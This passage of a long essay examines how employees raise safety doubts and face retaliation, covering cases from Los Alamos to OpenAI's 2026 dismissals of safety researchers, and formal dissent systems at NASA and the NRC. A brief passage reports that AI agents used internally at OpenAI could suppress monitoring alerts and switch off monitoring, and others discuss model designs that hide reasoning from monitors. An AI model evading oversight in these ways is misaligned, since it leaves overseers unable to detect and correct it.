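Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed strongly with Toner's recollection. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety. In court, Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI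 company. OpenAI's lawyers also got a witness named Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the board had received accurate information about safety reviews. The testimony is good evidence that the directors were poorly informed, but weaker evidence that Altman deliberately misled them about safety, because the accusers' accounts partly depended on one another. The joint panel's records would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If the directors had received those records directly, they would not have needed to rely on Altman or a hallway conversation.

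### When quiet escalation works

Despite these failures, raising a doubt privately with a senior person is often the right first step. A researcher who finds that a model can design a dangerous pathogen should not post the method in a staff chat. Someone who suspects a colleague of hiding test results may be wrong, and a private check spares that colleague an unfair accusation. An executive may also find it easier to reverse a decision before she has defended it in public.

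The informal route can also be fast. Hale's telephone call asking for pictures of Columbia set the military to work within an hour, while Rocha's written request was still with his department. But nobody had agreed who would decide whether the pictures were worth taking, and the engineers had set no deadline for an answer and had no plan for a refusal. When Ham cancelled the work, the informal route offered no way to appeal.

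A private warning should therefore go to a named person who has the power to delay the release, or who must pass it unaltered to someone who does. It should state when the sender needs a reply, and the sender should decide beforehand whom to approach if none comes. Formal dissent procedures can turn these conditions into rules, but an employee can also put them in an ordinary e-mail.

The deadline for an answer depends on how long the next step takes as well as on the release date. Suppose a company plans to release a model on the 20th and would need three days to arrange a hold, so the final decision must come by the 17th. If the board's safety committee needs four days to meet and consider the matter, the researcher should ask the chief executive for an answer by the 13th. A researcher who waits politely until the 18th will be too late to hold the release, even if the doubt is sound.

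Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, offers a working model. It reports each flaw privately to the company responsible and normally allows 90 days for a repair before publishing the details. The company gets time to protect its users, and it knows that ignoring the report won't prevent publication. The same rule would be reckless for a pathogen recipe, because no repair could make it safe to publish. In that case, the next step should be to go to a regulator or another body that can keep the details secret.

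Privacy can still keep people with separate evidence from finding one another. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and two employees notice different warning signs, each five times more likely to appear if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. An executive who hears about one sign should put the risk at about 9 per cent, and one who hears about both should put it at about 34 per cent if the signs are independent. If the employees go to different executives, each executive will put the risk at about 9 per cent. A confidential register that one person reads in full would bring the two reports together without showing either to the whole company.

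At the school, the caretaker checks the first-aid book and tries again, this time writing directly to the head. He attaches his original note and a photograph of the soot, and asks for the heaters to be turned off until someone has measured the air. He asks for an answer by noon and says he will phone the gas emergency service if he hears nothing.

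## When raising a doubt is treated as betrayal

Shortly before noon the head teacher calls the caretaker in to talk about the first-aid book rather than the heaters. The book contains private medical information, and the caretaker had no permission to look through it. The head asks whom he has told about the teacher's headaches, and whether he is still annoyed that nobody consulted him before hiring the heaters. Then the head takes the caretaker's keys and sends him home while the school investigates the breach of confidentiality.

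The caretaker did break a good rule, but nobody has measured the carbon monoxide, and the person who kept asking for a measurement has gone home.

Whether a doubt is right is a separate question from whether the person raising it can be trusted. Trust matters when listeners have to rely on that person's word. If the caretaker had only described yellow flames, the head could reasonably have wondered whether he held a grudge. Now that he has supplied a photograph of the soot, his motives hardly matter, because the head can have the air tested with a carbon monoxide meter, and the reading won't depend on who asked for the test.

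### From the doubt to the doubter

When someone raises a safety doubt, colleagues often begin by asking why that person is making trouble. Guessing at a motive is much quicker than testing a machine, which may take a week, so people are tempted to guess when a deadline is close. Someone who repeats a doubt can seem obsessed, and someone who takes it to another department can seem disloyal, even though both steps may be necessary to reach anyone who can act.

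Managers may then withdraw the doubter's access by leaving them out of meetings or by cutting off their contact with the customer, as Thiokol's managers did to Boisjoly after the Challenger disaster. This can be a sensible precaution if managers suspect a leak, but someone who lost access a month ago can no longer say whether the fault is still there.

If managers investigate how the doubter handled information, they are likely to find a breach of the rules. Managers usually want evidence for a doubt, and people who gather evidence copy files, show them to colleagues and read things that nobody sent them. The organisation can then dismiss the doubter for the breach without mentioning the doubt. Colleagues who know about both have to work out whether the doubt or the breach led to the dismissal.

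Proof that a fired critic broke a rule doesn't show whether the company fired them for the breach or for the criticism. Suppose 300 employees deal with outsiders, and 200 of them have used a messaging app that the company hasn't approved. If the company searches only the phones of its ten most outspoken critics in this group, it would probably catch about seven. Those seven would lose their jobs for breaking the rule, while the others who broke it would keep theirs because the company never checked their phones.

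Retaliation means punishing someone because they raised a concern. To distinguish it from ordinary discipline, it helps to ask whether the rule was clear, whether the organisation had enforced it before, whether others who broke it were treated the same way, and whether the organisation decided on the punishment before or after the person raised the concern.

### Joseph Rotblat's file

In early 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. He had agreed to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had apparently given up, and Rotblat asked to go home. In "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled that the intelligence chief at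 Los Alamos then produced a thick file on him, which contained the accusation that he planned to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into Soviet-held territory with the secrets of the bomb.

Rotblat wrote that he could easily show that some of the dated conversations in the file were invented. But he had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, yet insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

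This is Rotblat's own account, given 40 years later, and his objection was more moral and strategic than a doubt about safety. If he remembered correctly, the false suspicion that he was a spy kept his colleagues from learning his reason. Had they known it, they might have asked whether they still had the same reason to hurry.

### Rick Bright's removal

Rick Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the US agency that funds drugs and vaccines for emergencies. In the spring of 2020, President Donald Trump was promoting hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine as treatments for Covid-19, despite little evidence that they worked. Bright resisted making them widely available. In April the health department removed him and gave him a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health. In May he filed a complaint alleging retaliation for this resistance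 and for his earlier warnings about shortages of masks and other supplies.

Bright's lawyers said the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation complaints, had found reasonable grounds to believe that the department retaliated against him. The finding was preliminary, and the office recommended reinstating him for 45 days while it investigated further. The department did not reinstate him.

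The department replied that Bright himself had requested the emergency authorisation for the drugs. Bright said his superiors had ordered him to request it and that he had pushed for limits on the drugs' use. Alex Azar, the health secretary, said Bright's allegations had no merit and that he was not turning up for his new job. Trump called him a disgruntled employee. Azar's complaint about attendance, even if true, concerned Bright's conduct after his removal and so could not explain the removal.

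The Food and Drug Administration withdrew the authorisation in June after trials found no benefit. That supports Bright's doubt but doesn't prove why he lost his post. He had also given a journalist internal e-mails about the drugs, which the department could have regarded as a breach. The department settled with him in 2021, with back pay and damages, so no court ruled on its motive.

### How often people suffer for reporting

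The most useful surveys cover a broad group of employees, including those who have never complained. In the US Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, which Dungan, Young and Waytz later analysed, about a third of those who had been identified as the source of a report believed they had been threatened or punished for it. The Board's 1992 survey produced a similar figure. In Australia, A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 public servants for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008). About 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result.

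Some estimates of retaliation are much higher. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) found that 69 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or had to retire. But they sought out known whistleblowers, and people whose reports led to a quiet repair seldom become known. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the share of US employees who said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 21 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Retaliation probably did not nearly quadruple in seven years, so some of the rise may reflect who answered and how the survey worded the question.

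All these surveys measure what people believe happened to them. Someone who makes a report may mistake a manager's bad mood for retaliation, or never learn that she was denied a promotion because of it. Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left. If 100 people make reports, 30 suffer retaliation and 15 of those 30 resign, a survey of the remaining 85 will find a rate of 18 per cent instead of 30.

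Roughly a fifth to a third of people who report problems at large public employers face retaliation, ranging from cold treatment to dismissal. Most of the reports behind this estimate concerned waste or misconduct, not an unproven danger, and no comparable figure exists for AI laboratories.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up his equity so he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

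Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and bore Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, a US senator asked Altman that August for records of the changes.

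OpenAI never used the clause, but that is a weaker defence than it may seem, because the threat could keep people silent without being carried out. The secrecy also meant that outsiders who noticed how rarely former staff criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were content or had signed an agreement not to criticise it.

Kokotajlo also described pressure on people who stayed. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what those researchers could publish. A chilling effect is silence among people who have seen what happened to someone who spoke, but Kokotajlo used the term a little more broadly, since he did not attribute the effect to one person's punishment.

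In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the information was. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against foreign theft was badly inadequate. After a security incident, he sent it to some of the directors and received a formal warning. He said a lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The leak, he said, was a planning document on safety he had shared with three outside researchers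 for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI objected that it revealed the company's planning date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said managers told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. The two accounts can't both be right about the motive, but Aschenbrenner at least learned which document the company objected to, so people could ask whether it was confidential and whether colleagues often shared similar drafts, as he said they did.

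### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were well known for their safety work when OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni and Korbak studied chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. People can read it for signs of deception, but only if models keep writing it down. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

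All three had expressed alarm in public. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of how this happened. During the summer, AI workers discussed new designs that would let a model reason longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. In August he and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt,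 without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

METR had hired Greenblatt to help study the records of the Hugging Face breach. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

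On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

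The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. OpenAI replied the next day. The comparison below covers both sides' statements, including later comments to reporters.

| Subject | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Pretexts, which Korbak believes hid the company's objection to his safety concerns | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information, not safety concerns |
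| The Astra leak | None of them was the source, and they do not know who was | Its 9 October statement does not mention the leak |
| Outside groups | All contact was within their jobs | It did not link the dismissals to communication with METR |
| Signal | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
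| An executive's e-mail | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |
| Anything further | They heard rumours about a shared board memo, but nobody put the allegation to them | It found a further breach, which it has not described |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the leak damaged their own work, because they were trying to persuade rival companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. This gives them a plausible reason not to leak, though one of them could still have made a careless remark that someone else passed on.

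The explanations the dismissed researchers report receiving don't fit well with what OpenAI told journalists. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR and spoke of a pattern of misconduct. Wang said OpenAI had told her that she repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail, but a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. The spokeswoman may have meant that the problem was what Wang did with the access.

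### A breach that nobody has described

OpenAI's reply, printed in full in Financial Express, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said that it generally keeps employment matters private, that a public argument would not resolve anything, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

There are good reasons to withhold such details, which might reveal the secret that someone mishandled, expose a witness or invite a lawsuit. But without them, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's serious accusation and the accused cannot answer it. OpenAI could give the three the details privately, since they would already know anything they had seen or shared. It might still need to protect a witness. KJZZ reported that Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly and predicted that it would not.

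The three can't fully clear themselves either, because their disappearing messages, though a sensible protection against a stolen phone, also destroyed evidence that might have supported their account. Balesni has offered a less sinister explanation than retaliation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him would prefer to think that tired, overly suspicious people botched the investigation after a difficult summer.

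### Secrets worth protecting

A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a hostile government could use it without the safeguards. A leak can also harm safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the Astra report confused but worried that it might start an industry-wide race towards models that people can't monitor.

The threat from insiders is real. On 13 October US prosecutors announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* adds that, according to court filings, he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. These allegations have not been proven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the dismissals followed the arrest,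 but they came about two weeks before prosecutors announced it. OpenAI may have known about the recorder earlier.

Staff had complained that too many employees could see technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it stores its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. A company that acts on such complaints will have to enforce rules that some safety researchers find inconvenient, and it can't exempt people for having good intentions.

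A company can keep some information secret and still allow outside scrutiny. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of employees. It told its own staff to share information with them except in listed categories, including model designs, so a researcher can check what to leave out before a conversation.

### What is known about the four questions

OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not published the ones it applied. The three say the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, but that permission may not have covered the channel or every subject. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but employees may treat an app as permitted until someone forbids it. Whether the rule was clear is still an open question, which the text of the policies in September would largely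 settle.

The 2024 dismissals show that OpenAI had already punished alleged leaks, but there is no public evidence of whether it had ever disciplined anyone for using Signal or letting messages disappear.

Other employees also had meetings with the investigators, but it isn't known how many had used Signal with outsiders or what happened to them. In OpenAI's favour, 394 of its employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, by the researchers' own count, and the company plainly did not dismiss most of them. Employees could evidently voice general criticism and keep their jobs. Unlike most signatories, the three worked closely with outsiders and campaigned on a particular design, so comparing them with others who did both would tell us more.

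Wang says they were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Earlier in 2026 the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. It accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her case involved a different rule, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI enforces confidentiality.

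The timing is the best documented of the four matters, but it fits both explanations. The three had raised concerns for months before the dismissals. The leak investigation began after they raised those concerns and before they were dismissed, and it had an obvious cause, the story of 1 September. Their letter came after the dismissals, so it cannot have prompted the decision. Retaliation would become much more likely if internal messages from before September showed managers discussing how to remove them, and less likely if the first evidence against them came from a neutral search of everyone with access to the leaked design. Neither kind of record is public.

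### Since the House Democrats' letter

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and a letter from individual members cannot compel one.

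The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers concede less than that. They say they shared no confidential information, and their contact with METR was part of an investigation that OpenAI itself had arranged.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company signed its agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom, according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

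The researchers had also feared that outside assessors would get less access, and the evidence for that is stronger. In September Altman had promised assessors access like that of employees. Mowshowitz points out in a later thezvi post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. All three regard the new terms as a retreat, and they have a good case on access, although this is a first phase and OpenAI may widen it.

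Apollo Research, one of the assessors, is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The arrangement keeps rumours out of reports, but an employee who tells an assessor something that no document supports depends on the company to confirm it.

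California sued OpenAI the same day, asking the court to order changes to business practices that the state says endanger the public, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the case is about those risks, the court might never examine why three employees lost their jobs.

Meanwhile, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings support what the three had been warning about, but they have no bearing on whether anyone mishandled a document.

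### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Colleagues usually see a dismissal without the evidence behind it. The researcher from the earlier example has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that raising a doubt carries a 5 per cent risk of losing her job. After a critic is dismissed, she thinks it 80 per cent likely that the company was right, in which case her own risk is still 5 per cent. If the company was punishing criticism, she puts her risk at 30 per cent. Her overall risk is now 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 per cent. Her expected loss from raising a doubt has doubled from $150,000 to $300,000, even though she largely believes her employer.

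The effect is stronger when the rule is unclear. If an employee knew the critic had sent a design to a reporter, she could avoid doing that and continue to speak freely. If she knows only that the critic talked to outsiders and lost the company's trust, she may stop talking to outsiders altogether, including assessors the company wants her to help. After the Journal's report, Wang said employees might be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening.

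Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the conclusion, but his former colleagues would have good reason not to say this publicly. IBTimes UK notes that laboratory employees spoke anonymously to Axios for its November report on unreleased models, which suggests that fear has made people more careful about who they talk to but has not silenced them.

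OpenAI said that it remains "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and encourages fierce debate about safety. Employees can't tell whether this is true from the statement alone, because a company that punished critics would probably say the same thing. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI needs signals that would be hard to fake. It could publish rules for talking to outside safety groups, as the three asked, and then visibly promote people who criticise it within those rules, or leave them alone.

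At the school, the secretary knows that the caretaker did read the first-aid book, and she thinks the head was entitled to object. She had meant to ask the teacher with the headaches how she was feeling, but now she is afraid that even asking might count as prying into someone's medical records.

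## Formal rights to dissent and legal protection

The caretaker asked for an answer by noon, but nothing obliged the head teacher to give him one. A formal dissent procedure creates that obligation. It lets an employee put a disagreement on record and requires people who did not make the original decision to look at it. Whistleblower law gives employees a remedy if an employer punishes them for a report. The caretaker could have used both after the head sent him home. The procedure might have got the air in the classrooms tested and a court might have got him his job back, but the heaters could have stayed on in the meantime.

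### NASA's Formal Dissent

After Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority outside the shuttle programme to control technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who are senior specialists reporting to the Administrator, the head of NASA, through a separate chain from the one that runs the projects. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how this works at the Goddard Space Flight Center, where the engineering and safety chains also have separate funding. When Rodney Rocha asked for pictures of Columbia's wing through his engineering department, the mission's managers treated the request as optional. A technical authority has a recognised duty to take such a disagreement to higher levels.

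At NASA, anyone may file a Formal Dissent after a decision is made, whatever their seniority. The dissenter must have a clear rationale and believe the decision is against NASA's interests. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) says these interests should be read broadly to include safety and mission success. The two sides agree on a description of the dispute, and each sets out the risks it sees and its exact points of disagreement. A manager then decides. A dissenter who still objects can take the matter to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator. Goddard's director can also send an urgent case straight to headquarters.

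NASA called the process "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020, according to the change log in its governing policy (NASA (2023)). Older training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, let team members agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or dissent. The second option is useful because engineers disagree about something most weeks and could not appeal every time. NASA also wants dissents in writing. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* argue that writing a dispute down makes it less personal and often clarifies it enough for the two sides to settle it themselves.

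Hyde and his colleagues call the dissent process "data-driven" and expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. On the night before Challenger's launch, Roger Boisjoly could say that the cold would make the seals perform worse, but he could not quantify the danger. A strict technical authority might have told him to come back with data, when it would have been better to help him find some. Goddard's rules make the authority responsible for collecting the information needed to resolve a dispute.

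The slides also warn against "churn", which includes threatening to dissent in order to hold up decisions, and continuing to argue without ever filing a dissent. Asking people to file or move on is reasonable, but it could make someone with a half-formed worry drop it, because filing against a project manager is a large step.

NASA asks for a "timely" review of a dissent and lets the managers involved set the number of days. When a project manager and a technical authority disagree, NASA's project rules let the manager proceed "at risk" while more senior people resolve the dispute, as long as the next level up knows.

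### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two routes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has a more detailed system. An employee who objects to a draft document uses the Non-Concurrence Process. Once the agency has adopted a position, employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), but commissioners and certain political appointees cannot.

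Under the NRC (2023) directive on differing professional opinions (DPOs), filers describe the agency's position, explain what is wrong with it, and say what could happen if the agency keeps it. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can nominate reviewers. Filers cannot be wholly anonymous. A manager can file for them and conceal their identity from everyone else, but a freedom of information request might still expose it.

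The programme's manager checks that the filing qualifies, then tries to broker a quick agreement. If that fails, a panel, normally of three specialists, reviews the case. If the filer has submitted a list of nominees, one member comes from it, and no member may have authority over the filer. Under the directive, the panel should not consider the filer's qualifications or possible motives, a protection the caretaker lacked when the head asked whether he held a grudge.

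The panel is independent, but it only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and may therefore be defending their own office's work. The director has to give written reasons. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to finish a DPO in 135 business days: ten each for screening, informal settlement and choosing a panel, 75 for the panel's report, and 30 for the decision. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal, and the agency allowed another 77 for its answer. A case that used all of that time would take 227 business days, or about ten and a half months.

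The directive doesn't suspend the disputed position during this process. Senior officials must act "as appropriate" on a filing that seems to involve an immediate danger, and filers must carry out tasks that follow from the final decision even if they disagree with it. Managers therefore decide whether to pause, and a licence already in force stays in force unless one of them acts.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for finishing DPOs to 11 to 21 business days and for non-concurrences, which used to take 59, to 11 to 15, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff will rank each filing by safety significance, turn away issues the agency has already addressed, and work on a case full time instead of alongside other duties. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past cases had been slow and "not all that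 safety significant". Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to work faster.

Faster answers would help anyone who needs a doubt resolved by a deadline. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, and two cases cannot show whether the agency can finish a whole DPO in 21 business days. It used to allow 75 for the panel's report alone. Ranking doubts also requires someone to judge how serious each one is before anyone has studied it. King says the reviews will be as thorough as before, and the agency could check this by having a second panel review a few of the fast cases more slowly.

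### What the NRC found out about its own staff

Few people use the formal routes. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. The two processes together still receive only about ten cases a year or fewer, in an agency that makes thousands of decisions.

The counts don't show how often a filing changed anything. For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) interviewed the NRC's senior managers, people who had filed, and outsiders from industry and campaign groups. They largely agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That aim is respectable, but staff who file to get a safety problem fixed may not share it. Harrison also collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. The agency's tracking data could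 test only the complaints about slowness, and it confirmed them.

Harrison also compared the NRC with other organisations. At the Food and Drug Administration, a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation in a medicine review must write a memorandum explaining why. The agency found that its staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

An internal NRC study of reprisal, released with redactions in the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that in a 2015 survey, about 62 per cent of employees said they would use the formal processes for dissent and about 15 per cent said they would not. Of those who would not, 82 per cent said they feared the consequences. This group made up roughly one in eight of all employees surveyed. About a third thought that using the processes harmed careers, and about half didn't know.

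The longer record is more encouraging. The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, although it had not changed significantly since 2009. The contribution of the dissent procedures is hard to judge because so few employees had direct experience of them.

People who had filed were more critical. Government Executive (2014) reported that 25 per cent of them said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views. Utility Dive reported that every DPO filer who answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The NRC withheld these results from its own release because so few people had answered that readers might identify them. So few voluntary responses can't establish a rate, and people with a grievance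 may have been the most likely to reply.

Performance ratings provide some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checked claims that managers had lowered people's ratings for filing. He found several filers whose next rating was lower, but could not show that filing was the cause. Ratings also fall for ordinary reasons, especially when they start near the top of the scale. A fairer test would compare filers with colleagues who had the same earlier rating and did not file. With about ten cases a year, it would take a long time to gather enough for that comparison.

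It is also unclear whether the law protects a federal employee who uses a dissent channel. *Stifling Dissent*, by the US government watchdog POGO, notes that whistleblower statutes don't always cover disagreements about policy. The Office of Special Counsel, which looked into Rick Bright's complaint, calls the protection for using such a channel "untested".

### Teaching people to speak up

A procedure for raising concerns only helps people who can bring themselves to use it. Airlines have taught crews to challenge a captain since around 1980, as part of crew resource management, and hospitals later adopted the idea. Under the two-challenge rule, a common technique, a crew member who gets no adequate answer to a concern repeats it, and takes further action if the second attempt also fails.

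Most of the favourable results come from simulators and questionnaires. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, with a smaller effect on knowledge. In experiments by Kimberly Smith-Jentsch, Eduardo Salas and David Baker (1996), lectures and demonstrations improved people's attitudes to assertiveness, but only practice with feedback made them more assertive in a simulated task.

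Even practice in speaking up may not be enough to get experienced professionals to do it. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to receive training in speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. Those trained beforehand were not significantly more likely to speak up. The result rules out a dramatic benefit, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest one.

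Trials with real patients mostly measure harm, not how often staff spoke up. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) trained maternity staff at seven of 15 hospitals, chosen at random, in teamwork based on crew resource management. Across more than 28,000 births, the share with a serious complication fell from 9.0 to 8.3 per cent in the trained hospitals and from 9.4 to 7.2 per cent in the others. Training did shorten the time between deciding on an emergency caesarean and starting it, which was 21 minutes in the trained hospitals and 33 in the others.

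Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) found a better result at US veterans' hospitals. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent a year at 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet. But the study did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme included briefings and checklists, which might have saved lives even without nurses challenging surgeons.

An AI company might reasonably have its staff rehearse difficult conversations, with someone playing the impatient executive. A lecture is unlikely to do much. The medical training also deals with a surgeon who can stop at once, whereas a researcher who objects to a release may be asking someone who is not in the room for weeks of delay.

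### What AI companies promise their staff

The companies' public documents differ most in whether they treat a safety doubt as reportable at all. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy provides an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, and the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework directs staff to it for concerns about the framework. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy, and gave them a way to reach the board if the report concerned that officer. Anthropic also promised in the policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

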